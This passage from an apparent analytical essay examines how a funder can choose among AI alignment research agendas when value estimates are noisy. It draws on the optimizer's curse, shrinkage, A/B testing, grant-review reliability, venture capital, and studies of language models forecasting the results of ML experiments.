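1. Ordinary agendas need an enormous error to clear the bar, and their own value makes little difference. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An agenda worth 2 is then 56% more likely than an agenda worth 0 to clear a bar of 10, but only 4% more likely to clear a bar of 100. As the bar rises, ordinary agendas clear it at nearly the same rate, so the ones that pass have nearly the same average value as the whole group.
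2. Very bad agendas are rare and need even larger errors, so they hardly affect the average.
3. Some agendas clear the bar because their value and their error are both fairly large. For subexponential errors, this is much less common than a single enormous error.
4. A few agendas are so valuable that they almost reach the bar without any error. Each adds about t to the total, so they have to be rare enough to outweigh their size. For this reason, the theorem requires extreme values to be rarer than extreme errors by more than a factor of t.

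The first step fails if errors follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 1, an agenda worth 2 is about 80 million times as likely to clear a bar of 10 as an agenda worth 0. Thomas and Kwa also prove that if errors are sufficiently thin-tailed and value (V) has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted agendas grows without limit as the bar rises.

Choosing agendas whose estimates reach a threshold t is, on average, at least as good as choosing at random, as long as the errors are independent of value. For any given error x, an agenda passes only if its value V is at least t − x, and this condition can't lower its expected value. When the errors depend on value, even unbiased estimates can lead to choices that are worse than random. For example, errors might be as likely to be positive as negative but largest for the worst agendas, so that the highest estimates mostly belong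 to bad agendas with large positive errors.

The theorem describes what happens as t grows without limit, and a funder with 50 agendas to choose from can't be nearly that selective. In the right-hand column of the table, an agenda with an estimate of 5 still has an above-average expected value. The theorem also assumes that errors are heavy-tailed, without showing that this is true of errors about alignment agendas.

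### When errors are largest for mediocre agendas

Thin-tailed errors can also make selection fail if their size depends on an agenda's value. In a counterexample from discussion of the theorem, true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Estimates are perfect except for agendas worth between −1 and 1, whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

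Suppose a funder accepts agendas with estimates of 5 or more. Agendas actually worth 5 are so rare that overestimated mediocre ones outnumber them by about 19,000 to 1. The accepted agendas are worth 0.4 on average, compared with 1.2 if the errors were equally large for every agenda. Perfect estimates of the best agendas therefore lead to worse choices, because errors can no longer raise those agendas' estimates to the threshold.

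As the bar rises, the average value of the accepted agendas approaches 1 instead of growing indefinitely. The limit is above 0 because a high bar favours the best of the mediocre agendas, though the person who proposed the counterexample thought it was 0.

Vague agendas could produce this pattern. Critics can check the claims in a clear proposal, so an excellent one may receive roughly the estimate it deserves, while a vague proposal leaves more room for generous readings. If the vague agendas are mostly mediocre, the ones read most generously will fill the top of the list. The remedy is to judge how noisy each estimate is and shrink the estimates for vague agendas more. This could undervalue some original ideas, which may be hard to state clearly at first.

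### When the size of the errors is unknown

This remedy requires the funder to know how large the errors are. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) describes a hypothetical official who receives the results of 2,000 trials of health programmes. The programmes' quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. By the shrinkage formula, the official should estimate each programme's quality at half its measured result if the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, but at only a tenth if it is 3.

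Suppose half of the trials are precise and half are noisy. Even if the programmes in the noisy trials are one standard deviation better on average, the programme that looks best after shrinkage will probably still come from a precise trial.

If the official can't tell which trials are noisy, the result is evidence of how noisy its trial was. A result of 2.5 may well come from a precise trial, while a result of 5 almost certainly comes from a noisy one. By Neyman's formula, the expected quality is about 0.64 for a result of 2.5 and only 0.53 for a result of 5. Neyman also considers a more realistic case, in which the amount of noise follows a log-normal distribution across trials. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and falls for any higher result, so no result could convince the official that a programme was probably in the top quarter.

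Each error in this model comes from a bell curve, and the official is unsure how wide each curve is. That uncertainty is enough to make high results suspicious, because some of the curves may be very wide.

One commenter objected that the argument assumes real differences in quality are about as large as the errors. If the best programme is 10 standard deviations better than the mean, ordinary noise hardly matters. The commenter added that errors shrink as a trial gets larger and should follow a bell curve because of the central limit theorem, which covers averages of many independent observations. Neyman replied that he was modelling uncertainty about the size of the errors, which is hard to estimate when the trials are messy.

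The commenter is right about large, well-run trials such as Bing's. But an estimate of an alignment agenda's value isn't an average of many independent observations, so the central limit theorem gives no reason to expect its errors to be thin-tailed. The point about large differences in quality still applies to agendas, as long as the errors don't grow with the values.

### Errors that multiply

Errors probably grow with the values when an evaluator makes an estimate by multiplying guessed factors. If she thinks an agenda would solve 20% of the alignment problem when it would really solve 10%, her final estimate doubles, whatever the other factors are. Wide differences in value between agendas then don't make her errors negligible, because the errors are larger for more valuable agendas.

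The funder can still use the shrinkage formula if she applies it to logarithms. Let R be the ratio of an agenda's estimate to the median estimate. Then

log(adjusted ratio) = k log R, so adjusted ratio = Rᵏ

An estimate of 100 times the median shrinks to 10 times the median if k is 0.5, and to about 3 times if k is 0.25. These are typical values. Expected values are higher, but by the same factor for all agendas whose estimates are equally noisy, so the ratios between those agendas stay the same.

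For example, suppose an evaluator multiplies four independent guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, so her final estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 4. If the true values have a log standard deviation of 2, k is 0.68, and an estimate of 100 times the median shrinks to about 22 times the median. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of 4 instead, k falls to 0.34 and the estimate shrinks to about 5 times the median. The highest-rated agenda is the best choice in both cases.

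This would change if evaluators were sometimes wrong by a factor of a million, perhaps because they assumed something false. The errors could then be heavy-tailed even on the logarithmic scale. Thomas and Kwa's theorem would apply to the logarithms, and the very highest estimates would mostly be mistakes.

The researcher Greg Lewis used a different method to correct estimates of cost-effectiveness. Todd reports for 80,000 Hours that Lewis found the top programmes to be about half as cost-effective as they seem if ρ is 0.9. Todd thinks the health estimates in the 2006 ranking that included bednets were much less accurate than a ρ of 0.9 implies. When he repeated the calculation with ρ = 0.5, the top estimates fell to about a fiftieth of their original values.

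Shrinking the logarithms of the estimates gives about the same correction for ρ = 0.9 but a smaller correction for ρ = 0.5. In the 2006 ranking, the best 2.5% of programmes averaged 52 times the median. With ρ = 0.9, k is 0.81, and that estimate shrinks to about 25 times the median. With ρ = 0.5, k is 0.25, and it shrinks to about 2.7 times, a nineteenfold reduction. Researchers Todd spoke to favoured dividing the estimates for the better programmes by at least two, and possibly by ten or more.

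### Many small tests or a few precise ones

If a few ideas are far better than the rest, even a crude test may find them. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies when a firm should run many small tests instead of a few precise ones. In the model, the firm divides a fixed number of users among its tests, then adopts every idea whose expected value is positive given its test result.

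The best strategy depends on how heavy-tailed the ideas' values are. The proportion of ideas worth more than δ falls roughly as δ^(−α), so extremely valuable ideas are more common when α is small. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary version of the paper, gives an informal argument for why the threshold is α = 3. The argument assumes that tests are small and that ideas are slightly harmful on average, so the firm wouldn't adopt one without testing it.

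1. The result of a test with n users has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual users vary. If the firm adopts only ideas with results at least five standard errors above the mean, it will find nearly every idea worth more than 7σ/√n.
2. The frequency of ideas worth δ is proportional to δ^(−α−1). Multiplying by δ gives their contribution to total value, which is proportional to δ^(−α).
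3. Adding up the contributions of all ideas above 7σ/√n gives a total proportional to n^((α−1)/2).
4. If α is less than 3, the exponent is less than 1, so doubling the size of a test less than doubles the value it finds. The firm should then test every idea. If α is more than 3, doubling the size more than doubles the value, and the firm should run fewer, larger tests.

Suppose the firm replaces one test with four tests of different ideas, each a quarter of the size. If α is 2, the four tests find twice as much value in total as the single test. If α is 5, they find a quarter as much.

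Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from about 1,500 tests at Bing. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was 1.15. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter that quotes a later version of the paper, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains, and testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would increase productivity by about 17%. That forecast assumes the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones.

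The results were different for two measures of how much people used Bing in the long run. The estimates of α were about 4 and 3.8, which favours large tests. Engineers consider these measures more important, but usually base decisions on the short-run ones because changes in long-run use are hard to detect. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to very different settings, such as programmes to reduce poverty.

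Research agendas don't meet several of the model's conditions. Errors in an A/B test shrink as more users take part, but further study won't correct a false assumption that all the evaluators share. The model has no fixed cost for a test, whereas an agenda may need several people for a year before it produces anything. Bing can adopt every successful idea, and the gains roughly add up, but alignment agendas often overlap or depend on one another. Azevedo and colleagues excluded tests with signs of technical faults, because a few flukes could make the distribution of value look heavy-tailed when it isn't. Nobody has a comparable way to identify flukes among early results in alignment.

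The most serious problem is that a small pilot may not measure what matters. A Bing test usually takes a week or two and directly measures how users respond. A pilot of an alignment agenda might show that a method works on current models, but the agenda's value may depend on how the method works on later ones. In that respect, the agenda's value is more like Bing's long-run measures than its short-run ones.

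The argument for many small tests is stronger for agendas with early results that people can check. A small team developing a way to find planted faults in models might show within months that its method is far better than the alternatives. With the same time and money, a team in agent foundations might prove an interesting theorem, but the funder still wouldn't know whether the agenda was one of the rare outliers.

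## How well reviewers and investors have predicted which research succeeds

Experts choose among grant applications, conference papers and start-ups thousands of times a year, so researchers can compare many of those judgements with what happened later. Nobody has a similar record for alignment agendas. Most of the experts in studies of these judgements had an easier task than choosing among alignment agendas, because they were judging single projects in established fields.

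### What grant scores predict

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. A committee of scientists had scored each application, and the NIH had converted the score to a percentile, with 0 as the best. Li and Agha counted the papers each grant produced within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013.

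A grant score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 19% fewer citations. Li and Agha adjusted for the committee, the year, and the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. The difference was still 15%, so the reviewers had noticed something beyond the applicants' track records.

The scores were most informative about the biggest successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Grants near percentile 0 each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than grants near percentile 10, a gap as large as the average number of such papers per grant. Between percentiles 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. This is some evidence that committees can recognise outstanding work.

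*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed 102,740 of the same grants, keeping only those at percentile 20 or better because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. When one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Grants at percentile 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but scores from 3 to 20 were of little use for telling grants apart.

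The two analyses are compatible because a difference in averages can be real but small compared with the variation among individual grants. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference corresponds to about 96. The standard deviation of citations among all of Li and Agha's grants was 574.

The same data allow a rough comparison of realised and predicted skew. Citations per grant averaged 291. If they followed a log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the top tenth of grants received about half of all citations. By Li and Agha's unadjusted estimate, expected citations fall by 2% with each percentile point. If funded grants are spread evenly from percentile 0 to 20, the tenth with the best scores should therefore receive

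(1 − e^(−0.0203 × 2)) / (1 − e^(−0.0203 × 20)) ≈ 12%

of the citations, barely more than a random tenth. Some of the realised skew reflects differences between fields and years, which aren't a matter of merit. Even so, citations were highly concentrated in a few grants, and the scores revealed very little of that concentration beforehand.

### How selection hides accuracy

Li and Agha left out rejected applications because lack of money would have reduced those projects' results. This causes range restriction, in which a correlation looks weaker because the data cover only a narrow part of the range. Height helps people play basketball, but it is a much poorer guide to who is best among professionals, since nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, reviewers may be good at separating strong applications from weak ones and still look poor at it in a study of funded grants.

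Reversing the earlier calculation for agendas that researchers chose to propose gives an estimate of the effect of range restriction. In the reanalysis, the correlation between score and citations among funded grants was about 0.09. If scores and results follow bell curves and the NIH funds the top fifth of applications, the correlation among all applications would be about 0.19. Range restriction would therefore cut the measured correlation by about half, but even the full correlation isn't large.

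Predicted citations would also be more skewed across all applications than among the funded ones. If expected citations kept falling by 2% per point through all 100 percentiles, the best-scoring tenth of applications would hold 21% of the total, compared with 12% for the best-scoring tenth of funded projects. Nobody can check this, because it depends on what the rejected projects would have achieved.

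Selective funding can even reverse the relationship between review scores and later success. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's study had percentiles above 50, and among these, worse scores were associated with more citations. Programme officers had funded these grants out of order, presumably because they saw merits that the review committee had missed. Someone who studied only these grants might conclude that poor reviews predict success. Similarly, an alignment agenda that was funded despite poor reviews probably impressed somebody for another reason, so its later success would be weak evidence that the reviewers judge badly in general.

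### How much reviewers agree

Reviewers can't all be accurate if they give the same application very different scores. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH's review process, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that the NIH had funded, and found no agreement among the reviewers. An application's score seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) argues that this result doesn't show that grant review is arbitrary. It defines reliability as the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from differences between applications. If the applications are all good, that proportion is small even when reviewers judge well. With few reviewers per application, the estimate can also be zero when the true figure is higher. Pier's 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14. Reliabilities were above 0.6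 when Erosheva and her co-authors used the full range of applications to the NIH and to another US review body.

The largest recent study comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging helps, because independent errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability

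nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Reliability rose to between 0.50 and 0.65 with the three to five reviews that an application typically received. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Scores at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, show how range restriction affects these figures. They were closer together than the scores at any other funder, but also the least reliable. The applications' scores differed so little that even small disagreements between reviewers accounted for most of the variation.

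The Norwegian figures also help in judging Pier's result. If a single review has a reliability of 0.18 across all applications, and the NIH funds the 18% with the highest average of three reviews, new reviews of the funded applications would have a reliability of about 0.13, just inside Pier's confidence interval. With a starting reliability of 0.29, the figure would fall only to about 0.19, outside the interval. Range restriction can therefore explain much of the disagreement Pier found, though perhaps not all.

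A funder who replaced generalist reviewers with experts in each alignment agenda might get better reviews, but she shouldn't expect the experts to agree more. In the Norwegian data, only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, and specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists may notice more points on which informed people differ, and may also receive the most complex applications.

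Reviewers seem to agree more about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This fits the earlier point that rejecting agendas is easier than ranking them. However, part of the difference is due to chance, because when few applications pass the bar, two reviewers will often agree that one fails even if they are guessing.

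Averaging reviewers' scores may work against original ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funding agencies usually rely on average scores, and that novel proposals are less likely to score consistently high. An agenda with scores of 9, 9 and 2 would lose to one with three scores of 7. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether reviewers disagree because the agenda might be exceptional or only because it is hard to judge.

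### Agreement without accuracy

Reviewers can agree without being right. In slides on Pier's experiments, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 before the reviewers met. After they discussed the applications in panels, it was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels, so each panel had moved towards an opinion that the other panels didn't share. Long discussion among alignment researchers could produce the same kind of consensus.

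The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, have twice measured agreement between whole committees. In 2014 they sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). In 2021 they repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been three quarters.

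If the committees' judgements follow bell curves, results like these imply a correlation of about 0.5 between them. Each committee's estimate accuracy would then be about 0.7, by the rule given earlier for two groups with independent errors. But this measures how well each committee judges whatever both value, which may not be what makes a paper important. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, checked the papers' citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among the accepted papers, and some correlation among the rejected ones, many of which had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Range restriction may explain some of this, since the accepted papers all had fairly high scores.

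The NIH evidence has a similar gap. A reliability of 0.6 would allow an estimate accuracy of up to √0.6, or 0.77, but scores correlate with citations at only about 0.19, even after correcting for range restriction. Either the reviewers share many of the same mistakes or citations are a poor measure of what they were judging, and probably both are true to some extent.

### Betting on researchers

A funder who can't tell which project will succeed may still know which people tend to do good work. That could help, but ability varies less than luck in Sinatra and colleagues' citation model, which multiplies a scientist's ability factor, Q, by luck. They fitted the model to the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. By Daniel and Todd's calculation, the top 1% of papers account for 8.7% of the luck factor, while the top 1% of scientists account for 3.1% of Q. A paper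 at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many citations as one with median luck, while a scientist at the 99th percentile of Q gets 2.9 times as many per paper as the median scientist with the same luck.

These shares are enough to work out how the balance changes over a career.

1. Both factors are log-normal, so the earlier formula for top shares gives their log standard deviations. They are 0.97 for luck and 0.46 for Q.
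2. Squaring these gives log-variances of 0.94 and 0.21. For a single paper the two add up to 1.15, and Q accounts for 18% of the total.
3. Over n papers, the log-variance of average luck is roughly ln(1 + (e^0.94 − 1)/n).
4. With 7 papers this is about 0.20, so Q and luck matter about equally. With 28, the median number of papers in the model, it is about 0.05, and Q accounts for 80% of the differences in average citations.

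Scientists also differ in how many papers they write. If a funder knew every scientist's Q and future output, and the two were unrelated, the top tenth of scientists by expected citations would hold about 29% of the total. That is well above the 12% for the best-scoring tenth of NIH grants. The two figures come from different groups and different kinds of information, but they suggest that a funder may see more of the skew by comparing people than by comparing proposals.

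In practice she doesn't know anyone's Q. Daniel and Todd think it can be estimated once a scientist is about 15 years into a career. Sinatra and colleagues used a scientist's first 20 or 50 papers to predict later values of the h-index, a measure of citation record. This is partly easier than it sounds, because the index keeps counting new citations to those early papers. Many alignment researchers have published far fewer papers. The model also leaves out everyone who stopped publishing early, so it can't be used to predict which beginners will succeed.

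Some signs of ability appear sooner. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, each additional point is associated with 4.5% more citations to their later mathematical work, so ten more points corresponds to about 55% more. A funder could see these scores years in advance, but the difference they predict is small compared with the differences in what mathematicians eventually achieve.

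Betting on researchers also works less well if they spend their careers on a single agenda, because papers on the same agenda share some of their luck. Suppose half of the log-variance in luck comes from the agenda's founding idea and half from the individual papers. After 28 papers, Q would then account for only about 30% of the differences in researchers' average citations, instead of 80%. The even split is hypothetical, but any shared luck would lower the percentage that Q accounts for.

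A funder who trusts a researcher's ability should therefore leave them free to change agendas, because if the first idea fails, they may have better luck with another. The timing of success is also hard to predict. According to Daniel and Todd, each of a scientist's papers is equally likely to become their most cited, so a grant of two or three years could easily miss a very able researcher's best work.

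### What investors can tell in advance

Venture capitalists have a strong financial incentive to predict well, because a few companies produce most of their gains. The top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the portfolio's total market value.

In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf examined whether investors can predict at the start which companies will do well. They obtained the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm had given companies when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the companies' eventual performance was only about 0.1.

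Range restriction applies here too, because the firm had scored and funded only companies it already liked. If it funded the top 1% of the companies it considered, and scores and results followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 among the funded companies would imply about 0.3 among all the companies considered. But venture returns are far from a bell curve, and one enormous success can change the correlation considerably, so a single firm's figure is imprecise. It is also compatible with investors being quite good at turning down hopeless companies.

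Kerr and his co-authors see venture capital as a series of experiments. Investors put in a little money, watch what happens, and stop funding most companies that disappoint them. An invented example shows how this can replace foresight. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 10% chance of returning 80. Its expected return is 8, so paying for all of it at once loses 2 on average. Now suppose that the first 1 of the cost buys a test that reveals whether the project will work. The investor pays the other 9 only if it will, so her expected gain is

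0.1 × (80 − 9) − 1 = 6.1

The investment is now a good one, even though the investor is no better at predicting success than before. An alignment funder could do the same only with agendas whose early results correlate with their eventual value.

### Citations and market value as stand-ins

Citations and market value are imperfect measures of success even for grants and companies. Erosheva and colleagues note that there is no accepted standard for the true quality of a grant proposal. If citations are a noisy measure of value, and the noise is unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, the observed correlation is the reviewers' accuracy (the correlation between their scores and value) multiplied by the correlation between citations and value. If citations and value had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected NIH correlation of 0.19 would mean an accuracy of 0.38.

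Measuring success by citations can also make reviewers look better at predicting it than they are. Reviewers and the scientists who later cite the work belong to the same field and may prefer the same fashionable topics. Review scores would then predict citations even if neither had much to do with the value of the research. This is a particular worry for alignment, where an agenda with 500 researchers will produce more citations than one with 20 simply because its members cite one another.

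Citation counts also can't be negative, even when a paper does harm. If a paper makes dangerous AI systems easier to build, the people who build them may cite it often. A careful demonstration that a popular safety method doesn't work could save years of effort but receive few citations, because others would stop working on the method. Citation counts also don't show whether another group would soon have reached the same result.

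Market value is an even poorer measure of what an alignment funder wants to know. It reflects what investors expect a company's owners to earn, while the main benefits of a safer AI system go to people who never pay for the research. Start-ups also often compete in markets where the best product takes most of the customers, so a slightly better product can make a company worth far more. This isn't necessarily true of alignment agendas. If two methods both make AI systems safe, the second-best may be worth nearly as much as the best, but if only one works, the other is worth very little even if it is almost as good.

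## How well people and AI models predict the results of AI experiments

Many AI experiments produce a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. This score is a clearer measure of success than citations or market value, and it is often available within hours, so predictions are easy to check. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well experts and large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) predict such results. Predicting a benchmark score is a much narrower task than judging a research agenda, so these tests show how well people and models can predict under favourable conditions.

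### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of ideas that conference papers had already compared, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The task was to predict which idea had won on more of the benchmarks in the conference paper.

They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. For comparison, 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 of the pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

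| Who predicted | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 45 | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, full test set | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts judged only 45 pairs, which is too few to show that the model is better than they are. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the model on 29, with 95% confidence intervals of about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the model. Comparing the experts' 48.9% with the model's 77% on the full set would also be unfair, because Wen and colleagues describe these 45 pairs as challenging and the model did worse on them.

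The best experts' 60% is less impressive than it looks, because Wen and colleagues picked them using the same 45 answers that produced this score. If five people tossed coins to judge nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would be expected to get 6.2 right, or 69%. The experts' agreement with one another was also close to what chance would produce. They sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for coin tossers in groups of five. The chance rate is that high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

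Accuracy on pairs can be compared with the correlations in other studies. If estimates and true performance follow bell curves and the pairs are random, the share of pairs a judge gets right is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 64.4% then corresponds to an estimate accuracy ρ of about 0.44, and an accuracy of 77% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75. The 0.75 is far above the 0.19 for grant reviewers, even after correcting the reviewers' figure for range restriction.

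But the pairs weren't random, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the ones it was meant to replace. A judge who could spot the new method might therefore score well without understanding either idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the model was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference. These checks can't account for ideas that researchers abandoned after disappointing early results, which never reached the test set. The unpublished ideas are closer to what a funder sees, but 21 correct answers out of 33 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 78%.

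Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which Wen and colleagues call random guessing. But it may have done better than chance, because their scoring was stricter for models than for people. They asked the model about each pair of ideas in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25% on average, and one that picked an idea at random and kept to it would score 50%.

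In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that a much smaller model could learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, mostly for training, and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Under the same strict scoring, it was right on 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Its accuracy was higher when the gap between the two ideas was larger, at 71% for gaps of about one standard deviation and 85% for gaps of two or three.

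Mule and colleagues gave the training and test sets similar mixtures of publication years, so the model could learn from papers that appeared after the ones in its test, and the test didn't purely measure foresight. On results from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. The study can't show whether the newer dates, the unfamiliar fields or the inclusion of pairs with very close results affected this score most. Another version of the model, trained to reason before answering, scored 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues, so some of what these models learned does transfer.

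### Predicting how much an idea will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the score an idea would produce, rather than only choose the better of two ideas. Three language models proposed and carried out changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs. Five models predicted the new score from the task, the existing program, the idea and the code that implemented it.

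Of 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results. Bansal and colleagues measured every change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task. They fitted a line to the predictions as a function of the outcomes.

| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Implied slope of outcomes on predictions | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
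| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. This compares ideas by how they turned out, but someone choosing an idea knows only the prediction. She needs the slope of the line fitted the other way round, with outcomes as a function of predictions. That slope isn't a result from the paper, but it follows from the published figures. Write r for the correlation, and s_P and s_A for the standard deviations of predicted and actual changes. Then

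slope of predictions on outcomes = r · s_P/s_A

slope of outcomes on predictions = r · s_A/s_P

The slope of outcomes on predictions times the slope of predictions on outcomes equals the squared correlation, R². For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49 and the slope of predictions on outcomes is 0.61, so the slope of outcomes on predictions is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. An idea that Opus 5.5 placed 2σ above its average prediction came out, on average, about 1.6σ above the average outcome.

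Opus 5.5 underestimated the ideas that turned out very good and overestimated the ideas it predicted would be very good. Both are true because regression to the mean occurs whether we select ideas by their results or by their predictions. Even a forecaster whose predictions were right on average at every level would seem to underestimate large changes. If its R² were 0.49, regressing outcomes on predictions would give a slope of 1, but regressing predictions on outcomes would give a slope of only 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope in the second regression was higher, at 0.61, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. Scaling them up to correct the underestimate would make them worse.

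By the rule that a chooser gets a fraction ρ of the possible gain, choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea. That is probably too optimistic for a real choice, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. The proposals had to look reasonable and give no hint of this, but the outcomes still varied more than they would have if all the ideas had been meant to help. The mixture also made it easier to predict whether an idea would improve or worsen the score. Someone who knew only the proposer's aim would have been right about three quarters of the time, not far below the 82% for Opus 5.5.

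Sometimes the model that proposed a change and the model that forecast its effect were both wrong. GPT-6 Astra suggested a stronger penalty on large weights in the dog breed classifier as a change that should worsen the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1σ. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of any such change could be noise, and the R² that a perfect forecaster would reach is unknown. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for classifying dog breeds.

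### Ratings of whole projects

A research project takes longer than a training run, and its quality is harder to score. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared ratings of 43 NLP research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the resulting papers and code. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

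| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings beforehand and lower on all four afterwards. Their overall rating fell by almost 2 points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas. The difference between these falls is statistically significant, but the human ideas' final lead is not when each project counts as one observation.

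Nobody chose the projects for their high ratings, so the optimizer's curse can't explain this. Reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work. One called the result "pretty hard to predict" but said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Six AI proposals also included expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic tests. Leaving out those projects didn't change the conclusions. The excess optimism was specific to the AI ideas, so a funder who shrank every rating by the same proportion would still have ranked them first.

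Within each group, the early ratings barely predicted which projects would do well. Overall ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. The samples are small enough that both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers also weakens the measured correlation. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, so they probably differed less in value than research agendas do.

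### Adding past results and pilot experiments

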